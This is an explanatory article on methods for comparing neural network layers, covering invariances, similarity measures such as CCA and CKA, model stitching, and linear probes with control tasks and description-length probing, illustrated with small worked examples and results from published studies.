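# Probes, stitching layers and other trained auxiliary models for comparing neural network layers

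## Comparing layers by their activations

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights to make the final output correct, but doesn't specify what the layers in between should compute. Researchers therefore record and study activations to learn what such a layer represents, or whether two layers represent the same thing. Some train a small extra model on the activations, while others calculate a similarity score directly from them.

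### The activation matrix

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of two units, and one output. The first hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ − x₂. Both then apply the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the first activation plus twice the second, so the outgoing weights are (1, 2).

The input (1, 0) produces the activations (1, 1) and the output 3. The input (0, 1) produces (1, 0), because the ReLU turns the second unit's −1 into zero, and the output is 1. The input (2, 1) produces (3, 1) and the output 5.

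The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is the layer's representation of that input. Stacking these vectors, with one row per input and one column per unit, gives the layer's activation matrix:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In practice the matrix has hundreds or thousands of rows and columns. Two layers may differ in width, but comparing them requires the same inputs in the same order, so that row 17 of both matrices corresponds to the same image or text. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each column as a vector of one unit's responses over a whole dataset, and a layer as the space that those vectors span.

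### Changes that later layers can undo

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap the two hidden units above, along with their outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. We therefore can't compare two layers by matching the first column of one matrix with the first column of the other, and so on.

Swapping is the simplest case of a more general fact. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write the next layer as σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β its biases and σ is its nonlinear function. Multiply the activations by any invertible matrix A and the weights by its inverse, and the product is unchanged, since XA · A⁻¹W = XW. Three kinds of matrix come up again and again:

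- A permutation reorders the units.
- An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the representations. It keeps every distance and angle between them. Permutations are a special case.
- An invertible linear transformation may also stretch or shear them, as long as some other matrix can reverse the change. Orthogonal transformations are a special case of this one.

The table shows an example of each applied to the small network. The third column gives the outgoing weights that restore the outputs 3, 1 and 5.

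| 2-by-2 matrix, row by row | New activations for the three inputs | Outgoing weights | Distance from the first input to the second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change: (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 0), (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 |
| Permutation: (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 1 and 2 |
| Orthogonal: (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 1.4), (0.6, 0.8), (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | 1 and 2 |
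| Invertible linear: (1, 0), (0, 10) | (1, 10), (1, 0), (3, 10) | (1, 0.2) | 10 and 2 |

Compared unit by unit, the rotated layer would look very different from the original, although the output weights can extract the same result from both. Unlike the rotation, the stretch in the last row changes which inputs lie close together. The first input's nearest neighbour was the second input before the stretch and is the third after it.

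The problem also occurs in real networks. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then paired units across two of the networks by how strongly their activations correlated over the validation images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so reordering the units aligned only part of the layer. Groups of units often spanned a similar space in different networks even though the individual units differed.

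How much freedom a layer has depends on its nonlinear function. The rotated layer in the table contains an activation of −0.2, which no ReLU can produce, so a ReLU layer could never have learned that rotation, even though later weights could undo it. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which transformations applied before various nonlinear functions can be replaced by transformations applied after them. For the ReLU, these are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. They tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer just before its ReLU, freezing the weights up to that point and retraining the later layers for 50 passes over the data. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation.

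Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow more ways to change the activations without changing the output. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which does not itself pass through a ReLU. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate the whole stream by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the network's output, by folding Q into the weights that write to the stream and the reverse rotation into the weights that take it as input. This works with RMSNorm, the normalisation step between blocks, because RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which a rotation can change, but the paper shows how to fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights first.

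A single transformer can therefore permit different changes in different places. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists only permutations for a feed-forward layer that uses the common GELU function, orthogonal transformations for the residual stream, and any invertible map between certain pairs of weight matrices inside an attention head. A researcher who compares two layers has to decide which of these differences to ignore.

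### Choosing an invariance

That decision is a choice of which transformations the similarity measure should be invariant to, meaning that applying them to a representation leaves the score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey, points out that a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by such a transformation. Too little invariance produces differences that are artefacts of unit order or rotation, while too much hides real differences.

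Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores every affine transformation, meaning an invertible linear transformation plus a constant shift. The argument for ignoring these is the one above, that a change should not count if the next layer can undo it. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the pairs of directions in two representations that correlate most strongly.

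Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections, one of which is arithmetical. If we keep only the first two inputs of the small network, the activation matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). This matrix is invertible, so an invertible transformation can turn it into any other invertible 2-by-2 matrix. A measure that ignores such transformations must therefore give the same score to every layer whose activation matrix is an invertible 2-by-2 matrix. The same happens whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and the inputs' representations are linearly independent. This is a practical concern for wide layers. According to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), the first layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million activations per image.

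The other objection is that stretching a representation changes what the network learns next, even if it doesn't change the present output. This is because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step, learns faster along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with different random starts develop similar directions of largest variation, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information. They proposed ignoring only orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling. Their preferred measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), does this by scoring how closely the similarities between inputs in one representation match those in the other.

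This proposal also has a drawback. The stretch in the table multiplies one unit by ten, which a ReLU layer permits, but CKA would still register a difference. Ignoring such unit-by-unit scaling as well as rotations would not solve the problem, because the two together generate every invertible linear transformation, so the first objection would apply again.

### Which layers researchers compare

Most studies compare layers within one network, corresponding layers of two networks, or one layer at different times in its training.

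Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, made the first two comparisons for 24 language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fed 2,048 web texts to each model and, at every layer, identified each text's ten nearest neighbours, the other texts with the most similar activations. For one text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. But layer 10 shared seven of its ten neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from another company with a different architecture, and layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40. Across the models, representations changed with depth, and layers at proportionally similar depths resembled one another. "The same layer" in two networks of unequal length therefore has to mean the same relative depth, and researchers can't assume even that correspondence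 without evidence.

To compare layers over time, researchers take snapshots of a network during training and measure how close each layer is to its final state. Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input broadly settle first. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used CKA to find the same order in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots. Similarity to the final state also varied with model size. A fifth of the way through training, it averaged 0.8 for the feed-forward layers of the model with 2.8 billion parameters, against around 0.5 for those of the two smallest models. They tested one model family trained on one dataset, so the figures may not apply to other models or datasets.

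### Two families of method

Some methods train an auxiliary model, a small model used only to study the network. The network's weights are frozen, or held fixed, while the auxiliary model learns from the network's activations. Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer and compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without altering what they measure. A probe predicts a label from one layer's activations. Other auxiliary models predict a second layer's activations, or serve as a stitching layer, which converts the activations of one network (the source network) into input for the later layers of another (the receiving network).

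The other family consists of closed-form measures, such as CCA and CKA, which compute a score from two activation matrices using standard matrix operations, without gradient descent. The two families differ in procedure, and ordinary linear regression is a borderline case. It fits a map from one layer to another, but a formula gives the best fit directly, and Kornblith and colleagues list it among the similarity measures.

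Raghu and colleagues drew this contrast when they introduced SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards directions with little variance. They wanted to compare every layer at every stage of training with every layer of the finished network, which takes 5,000 comparisons for ten layers and fifty snapshots. They wrote that SVCCA made this practical because it needed less computation than methods that require "training an auxiliary network for each comparison". They cited as examples Alain and Bengio's linear probes, the stitching experiments that Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi published in 2015, and the maps between layers in Li and colleagues' work. Some of these auxiliary models are simpler than the word "network" suggests, since a linear probe is a single matrix of weights and a bias.

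### Decoding, geometry and interchangeability

These methods also differ in what they measure. Probes test what can be decoded from a layer, one factor at a time. Alain and Bengio frame this as asking whether there is any information about a given factor in this part of the model. CCA and CKA measure geometric similarity, which is how closely two sets of representations match in shape, ignoring the chosen transformations. Stitching tests interchangeability. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way to measure how far one representation can replace another.

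In the small network, different comparisons give different answers. With the original outgoing weights (1, 2), the rotated activations from the table produce outputs of 2.6, 2.2 and 7 instead of 3, 1 and 5. A stitching layer that reverses the rotation restores the correct outputs. The stretched layer also works after stitching, and a linear probe can decode from it whatever it could decode before the stretching, but the layer's geometry has changed.

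Now suppose another network has a hidden layer with only the second unit, so that the three inputs give 1, 0 and 1. A probe on this layer can tell perfectly whether x₁ is greater than x₂, just as a probe on the original layer can. But no stitching layer could make it a substitute for the original, because the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1) now have the same activation but need different outputs, 3 and 5. The original layer can replace this one, using a stitching layer that drops the first unit.

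Almudévar and Ortega (2026) generalize this asymmetry in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Two representations are equivalent for a task only if each can replace the other, so a researcher must test stitching layers in both directions. They also prove that two representations containing the same information about the input are equivalent for every task that the input determines. Equivalence on one task does not imply equal information, because two networks can do the task equally well after discarding different irrelevant details. The proof assumes exactly equal information and stitching layers of unlimited power. A high CKA score on a sample of inputs is a much weaker condition and does not guarantee equivalence.

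The geometry of a layer's activations also doesn't show how the rest of the network uses them. Changing the small network's outgoing weights changes its outputs but not its activation matrix. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines this in networks without nonlinear functions, where the mathematics is tractable. In these networks, how well a linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mostly on the type of solution each had reached, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

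Comparing layers by decoding can mislead when they come from different depths. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that a linear probe on an early layer will generally do much worse than one on a late layer, even if the early layer belongs to the better network. At the early layer, the classes are not yet easy to separate with a linear classifier. Stitching avoids this problem because the receiving network's remaining layers finish the computation.

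## Training a linear probe on every layer

The simplest auxiliary model is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio trained one on each layer of a network to predict the same classes as the network. A probe's error shows how well its layer separates the classes, so plotting the errors against depth shows where the separation happens. Grégoire Montavon and two colleagues had done something similar in 2011, but they compressed each layer before fitting a linear classifier. They found that deeper layers needed fewer dimensions to reach good accuracy.

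### Fitting the probe

Suppose a network sorts inputs into D classes, and let h_k stand for the representation of one input at layer k. The probe for that layer is

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

W contains one row of weights per class and b contains one bias per class, so W h_k + b is a list of D scores. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A researcher then proceeds as follows:

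1. Run labelled inputs through the frozen network and record the activations of every layer.
2. For each layer, adjust W and b to minimise the cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class.
3. Measure the loss or the error rate on inputs that the probe did not train on.

Alain and Bengio also attached probes to networks that were still training. Backpropagation would normally carry the gradient of the probe's loss through h_k into the network's own weights, changing the network to suit the probe. A stop-gradient operation prevents this by treating h_k as a constant, so the probe's loss updates only W and b. Alain and Bengio's diagrams mark the connection between network and probe with the symbol for a diode, a component that lets current pass in only one direction.

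The third step matters most for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are training inputs, some W can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Perfect training accuracy is then no evidence about the layer. For this reason, Alain and Bengio preferred the loss on held-out data, though they mostly reported error rates, which are easier to interpret. Later researchers developed the control task to test how well a probe can fit random labels.

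### Why convexity matters

For one example with scores z₁ to z_D and correct class y, the cross-entropy is

$$-z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term is linear in the scores and the second is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The scores are linear in W and b, so the loss is a convex function of W and b, and so is its average over all the examples. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution.

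A linear probe's loss is convex, so a probe that trains for long enough approaches the best loss that any linear classifier could reach on that layer's training data. This makes probes on different layers comparable. If training could end in a poor local minimum, a high loss at layer 5 might only reflect that probe's initialization. People repeatedly suggested probes with several layers to Alain and Bengio, who considered them premature because their loss is not convex.

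Convexity does not guarantee that a best probe exists. Once a probe separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up W and b always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Researchers usually prevent this by adding an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fit each probe with an L2 penalty and at most 1,000 iterations of L-BFGS, an optimiser that processes the whole training set at each step. The penalty makes the result depend on the scale of the activations, since small activations need large weights, so they first shift and rescale each activation to mean zero and variance one.

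### Layers with too many activations

Some layers are too wide to probe directly. One layer that Alain and Bengio probed in Inception v3 produces 426,320 activations per image, so a direct probe for 1,000 classes would need 426 million weights. That many weights take up storage and make it easy for the probe to overfit.

Alain and Bengio list three ways to reduce the number:

- Keep a random subset of the activations, always the same ones. They kept 1,000 per layer for Inception v3.
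- Learn a projection to fewer dimensions. They advise against this, because the projection matrix may be larger than the probe.
- Pool each channel. A layer in an image network usually consists of channels, each of which records one kind of pattern at every position in a grid. Pooling replaces a channel with a single number, such as its average, so only as many numbers remain as there are channels. They did this for the image classifier ResNet-50.

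Each reduction can bias the comparison between layers. Keeping 1,000 activations retains a quarter of a layer with 4,000, but only about 0.2% of a layer with 426,320. Alain and Bengio say this gives smaller layers an unfair advantage, and they found no simple, fair solution. They considered the results roughly comparable because 13 of their 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 activations. But the first layers are the largest and lose the most, so random subsets alone could produce some improvement with depth.

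Pooling has a similar effect. It discards the position of each pattern, so the early layers, which have the finest grids, lose the most spatial detail. In ResNet-50, each average covers 49 positions in the last block and many times more in the first. The number of channels also grows with depth, so probes on later layers have more inputs. *OOD-Probe* (2022) instead keeps every value by flattening channels, height and width into one long vector. This is feasible for the small networks in that study, but probes on different layers have very different numbers of weights and differ in how easily they overfit.

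### Less information, better probes

Each layer computes its activations from the layer before it, so it can't contain anything about the input that the previous layer has lost. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. X can be the input or its label, and Y and Z two successive layers. Yet probes on deeper layers usually do better.

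This is possible because a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the label, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the hexadecimal code of its file. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

A small numerical example shows the same thing. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the label be their product. The last column of the table gives the activations of a hidden layer with two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

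| x₁ | x₂ | Label x₁x₂ | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | (0, 2) |

A linear probe on the input computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin m, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The four margins are

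- w₁ + w₂ + b
- −w₁ + w₂ − b
- w₁ − w₂ − b
- −w₁ − w₂ + b

They add up to zero whatever the weights are, so they can't all be positive, and no linear rule gets all four cases right. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 gets every case right except (−1, −1).

With two classes, the cross-entropy of one case is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The four margins average zero and the function is convex, so the average loss is at least ln(1 + 1) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The probe reaches this minimum with all its weights at zero, when it gives each label a probability of one half. The rule that gets three cases right has a higher loss, about 1.00. Because training minimises loss, it can fail to find a more accurate rule.

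Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input provides no new information, since x₁ and x₂ already determine it. But it makes the classes linearly separable. A probe with a weight of 5 on the product and zero on everything else has a margin of 5 in every case and a loss of 0.007.

The hidden layer achieves the same separation while losing information. Its two activations add up to 2 when the label is +1 and to 0 when it is −1, so their sum minus 1 equals the label. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) now have the same representation, so the layer contains 1.5 bits of information about the input instead of 2, including the full bit that specifies the label.

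The separation requires the ReLU. If a layer only multiplied its input x by a matrix A, a probe on that layer would compute W(Ax) + b, which is still a linear function of x. So a linear step can't lower the best training loss a probe can reach, although it can affect how quickly the probe learns and how well it generalises.

### What the first probes found

Alain and Bengio first tried their probes on a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and two fully connected layers. They placed a probe before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. When the network's weights were still random, the probes' test error already fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. The first ReLU produced the largest improvement, as one would expect if the nonlinear steps separate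 the classes. A good probe result on a trained network may therefore be due in large part to its architecture, and an untrained copy is a useful baseline.

After training, the probes' error fell at every step through the network, with one small exception just before the ReLU of the first fully connected layer. The step to that point is purely linear, so a probe there had no advantage over the one before it.

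Alain and Bengio then probed a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input. At three points the image grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles. They wanted to know whether the representation changes mainly at these points or improves a little in every block. The table gives each probe's validation error. The middle column follows from pooling each channel to one number.

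| Position | Numbers per image after pooling | Validation error of successive probes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls from 0.99 to 0.31 and rises only once, by 0.01. The initial error is not very informative, because pooling reduces a whole photograph to three numbers, one for each colour. The growing number of channels could also explain part of the fall, but not the improvements within each row of the table, where the number of channels stays the same. Those improvements account for 0.53 of the 0.68 fall, so most of the separation in ResNet-50 came from gradual refinement.

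Alain and Bengio tracked the probes on Inception v3 during about two weeks of training on ImageNet. All the probes started with an error of about 100%, but by the end, linear separability rose almost steadily with depth. Inception v3 also has an auxiliary branch, a second classifier partway up the network that contributes to training. Alain and Bengio suspected that this branch might learn faster than the main classifier at first. They found with the probes that it did, but its lead was small.

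Their last experiment used probes to diagnose a fault. They built a network for MNIST with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, deliberately too deep to train in the usual way. Then they added a skip connection that carried the input straight to the second half of the layers. The network now learned, and its loss looked normal. But the probes showed that the first 64 layers passed on no useful signal, even though their weights were not zero. The second half had learned to work without them. It can hold information that the first half lost without violating the data processing inequality, because the skip connection gives it a separate copy of the input.

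### When the last layer is not the best

Alain and Bengio found the steady improvement surprising because a network's training objective directly requires only the last layer to separate the classes. In all their experiments, though, the probes predicted the same classes the network had learned to predict. With other labels or other kinds of images, an earlier layer often works best.

Odonnat and colleagues ran the largest study of this in vision models. They probed 15 vision transformers, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on 18 sets of images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch, and they averaged these vectors to get one representation per image. They probed eight places inside each block, including the residual stream, where researchers usually place the probe. In all, they trained and tested nearly 90,000 probes.

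The benefit of choosing the best place to probe depended on the images. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 model, a probe on the final residual stream classified flowers with 99.6% accuracy, and probing the best place in the network added only 0.1 percentage points. On Quickdraw, a dataset of simple line drawings, the best place raised accuracy from 59.6% to 68.0%. Across the 18 datasets, the gain was generally larger when the images were harder for a probe at the end of the network to classify (rank correlation 0.87).

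These gains are upper bounds, because Odonnat and colleagues used test accuracy to pick the best place to probe, out of 192 in a model with 24 blocks, so some of the gain is luck. They also tested a fixed choice, the activations just after the nonlinear function in the last feed-forward layer. It beat the residual stream in 64% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. But for one model, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, it lowered the average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%.

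The feed-forward activations are also longer vectors than the residual stream, often four times as long, which could favour them in the way described above. To test this, Odonnat and colleagues probed the same layer just before its nonlinear function, where the vector is equally long. Those probes did worse than probes on the residual stream, so length alone does not explain the gain.

Two experiments by Odonnat and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the training images and the probing images is a cause. In the first, they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on versions with added noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. The best layer came earlier as the corruption got stronger. In the second, they probed a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning (further training) on the dataset in question. Before fine-tuning, the middle layers gave the best results on the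 less familiar datasets. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer, as in Alain and Bengio's networks. The second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the network's training, not the architecture or the images.

This may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some concluded that the last layer is best in most vision transformers, and that only models trained to predict an image piece by piece benefit from earlier layers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vision experiments behind this conclusion used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data.

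A probe can score worse on the last layer even when that layer still contains the information. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, probed a ResNet on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. They measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. Probes trained on the ordinary training data scored 79.4% on the layer just before the classifier and 86.7% on the layer before that. Probes trained on held-out images with a different mix of backgrounds scored 93.9% and 94.0%. The type of bird could therefore be decoded almost equally well from both layers, but the probe trained on misleading data relied more on the background when it used the last layer.

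Accuracy can also fall and then recover within one network. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) probed the last stage of two object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in an image. They trained the probes to reproduce the detector's final predictions instead of the true labels. Accuracy dropped in the middle layers, then rose sharply towards the end. For naming the objects, this happened only on datasets with many classes. Low accuracy in the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that a network has a fault like the one in the 128-layer network.

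### Comparing two layers through their probes

A researcher can use probes to compare any two layers, even if they have different widths or belong to different networks, by training a probe on each with the same labels and comparing the accuracies. The labels are easier to decode from the layer whose probe is more accurate, but two layers with equally accurate probes may still represent the inputs quite differently.

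A finer comparison is how often the two probes make the same prediction. If each is right on 80% of the inputs, they agree on at least 60% of them and possibly on all. Measuring agreement requires no labels once the probes are trained, so it works on any input.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, used agreement to follow a layer through training. They trained image classifiers for 4,000 passes over the data, or epochs, which is long after the networks had begun to classify every training image correctly. Most of the networks learned to sort CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To compare a layer at two epochs t and t′, they trained a separate probe on the layer's activations at each. They then chose three training images at random and took the plane through them, which consists of blends of the three images. They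 repeated this for 500 planes and marked out a grid of 2,500 points on each. The similarity score is the share of these N = 1,250,000 points at which the two probes predict the same class:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{Probe}_t(x) = \mathrm{Probe}_{t'}(x)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the predictions match and 0 otherwise.

Sharon and Dar compared the results with CKA on the same layers. According to CKA, the first layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, hardly changed during training. The agreement between its probes varied much more, which suggests that small changes in the layer's geometry affected how it separated the classes. When the network trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, its first layer unexpectedly became more similar to its random starting state again by both measures. This happened around the time the network began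 to fit its training images perfectly. The probe results indicated that the reversal was temporary, since the layer could differ from its starting state again by the end of training.

Agreement between probes depends on the task. Two layers may score close to 1 because they represent the ten classes similarly, even if they differ in everything else. Most of the points on the planes are blends that don't look like real photographs, so the score partly reflects how the probes behave on inputs unlike their training data.

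Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two linear rules on the same layer can disagree. In the product example, the scores x₁ + x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1 each get three of the four cases right but make the same prediction in only two. Neither rule minimises the loss, and two probes that reached a unique minimum would agree everywhere. But Sharon and Dar trained each probe for only ten epochs, and they acknowledge some randomness in the training. Training two probes on the same layer from different starting weights would show how much disagreement comes from the probes themselves.

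## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

When a probe reaches 97% accuracy on held-out data, the labels are predictable from the layer. But the accuracy alone doesn't show how much of that success comes from the layer and how much from what the probe learned in training. For example, if the labels are parts of speech and the layer only identifies each word, the probe can learn from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. It can then score well even though the layer represents nothing about grammar. Even if the layer does represent grammar, the rest of the network may not use that information. Researchers have developed different tests for these two problems.

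### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on meaningless labels. They probed ELMo, a language model that first represents each word on its own, in an embedding layer, and then adds context in two recurrent layers. For part-of-speech tagging, they proceeded as follows:

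1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, roughly in proportion to the tags' real frequencies.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activations, using the random tags.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

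If "dog" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every training and test sentence. A probe can therefore score well, but only by memorising each word's tag. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out sentences.

They built a second control task to accompany the task of predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The table gives percentage accuracies for the first recurrent layer. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix.

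| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the larger probes tag parts of speech equally well, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any tag for almost any word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the layer. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

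Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe there may rely on word identity instead of a representation of grammar. This is a plausible explanation for the small difference in accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

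The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard baseline, but a control has to match whatever shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state lies. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

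### Description length

Control tasks require the researcher to choose a suitable probe size. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead treats the labels as a message to compress and measures how much effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's activations x₁ to x_n, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to y_n. A good code spends −log₂ p bits on a label to which the probe gives probability p. With a finished probe, the whole message would therefore take

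$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy added up over the data. But Bob can't decode the message without the same probe, and sending its weights costs bits too. The online code gets round this by letting Bob train the probe himself:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. They also divide the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n.
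2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the probe on those labels and obtain identical weights θ₁. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block, until Bob has all the labels.

Adding up the blocks gives the online code length:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 p_{\theta_{s-1}}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

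B_s contains the examples in block s, and the probe that encodes them has trained on all the earlier blocks.

For example, 1,000 labels in two classes can be sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. On layer A, a probe trained on 100 examples already gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, or 0.152 bits per label, so the total is 100 + 61 + 76 = 237 bits. On layer B, the probe reaches only 0.6 after 100 examples, or 0.737 bits per label, and 0.9 after 500, so the total is 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the code for layer B is about twice as long because its pattern takes more examples to learn.

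Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers and both the real and the control tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First recurrent | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second recurrent | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

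On the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate with random tags than with real ones, because each word always gets the same random tag, while its real part of speech can depend on the context. The code length is still shorter for the real tags, because memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes far more data than learning a regular pattern. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but code length was never shorter for the random tags.

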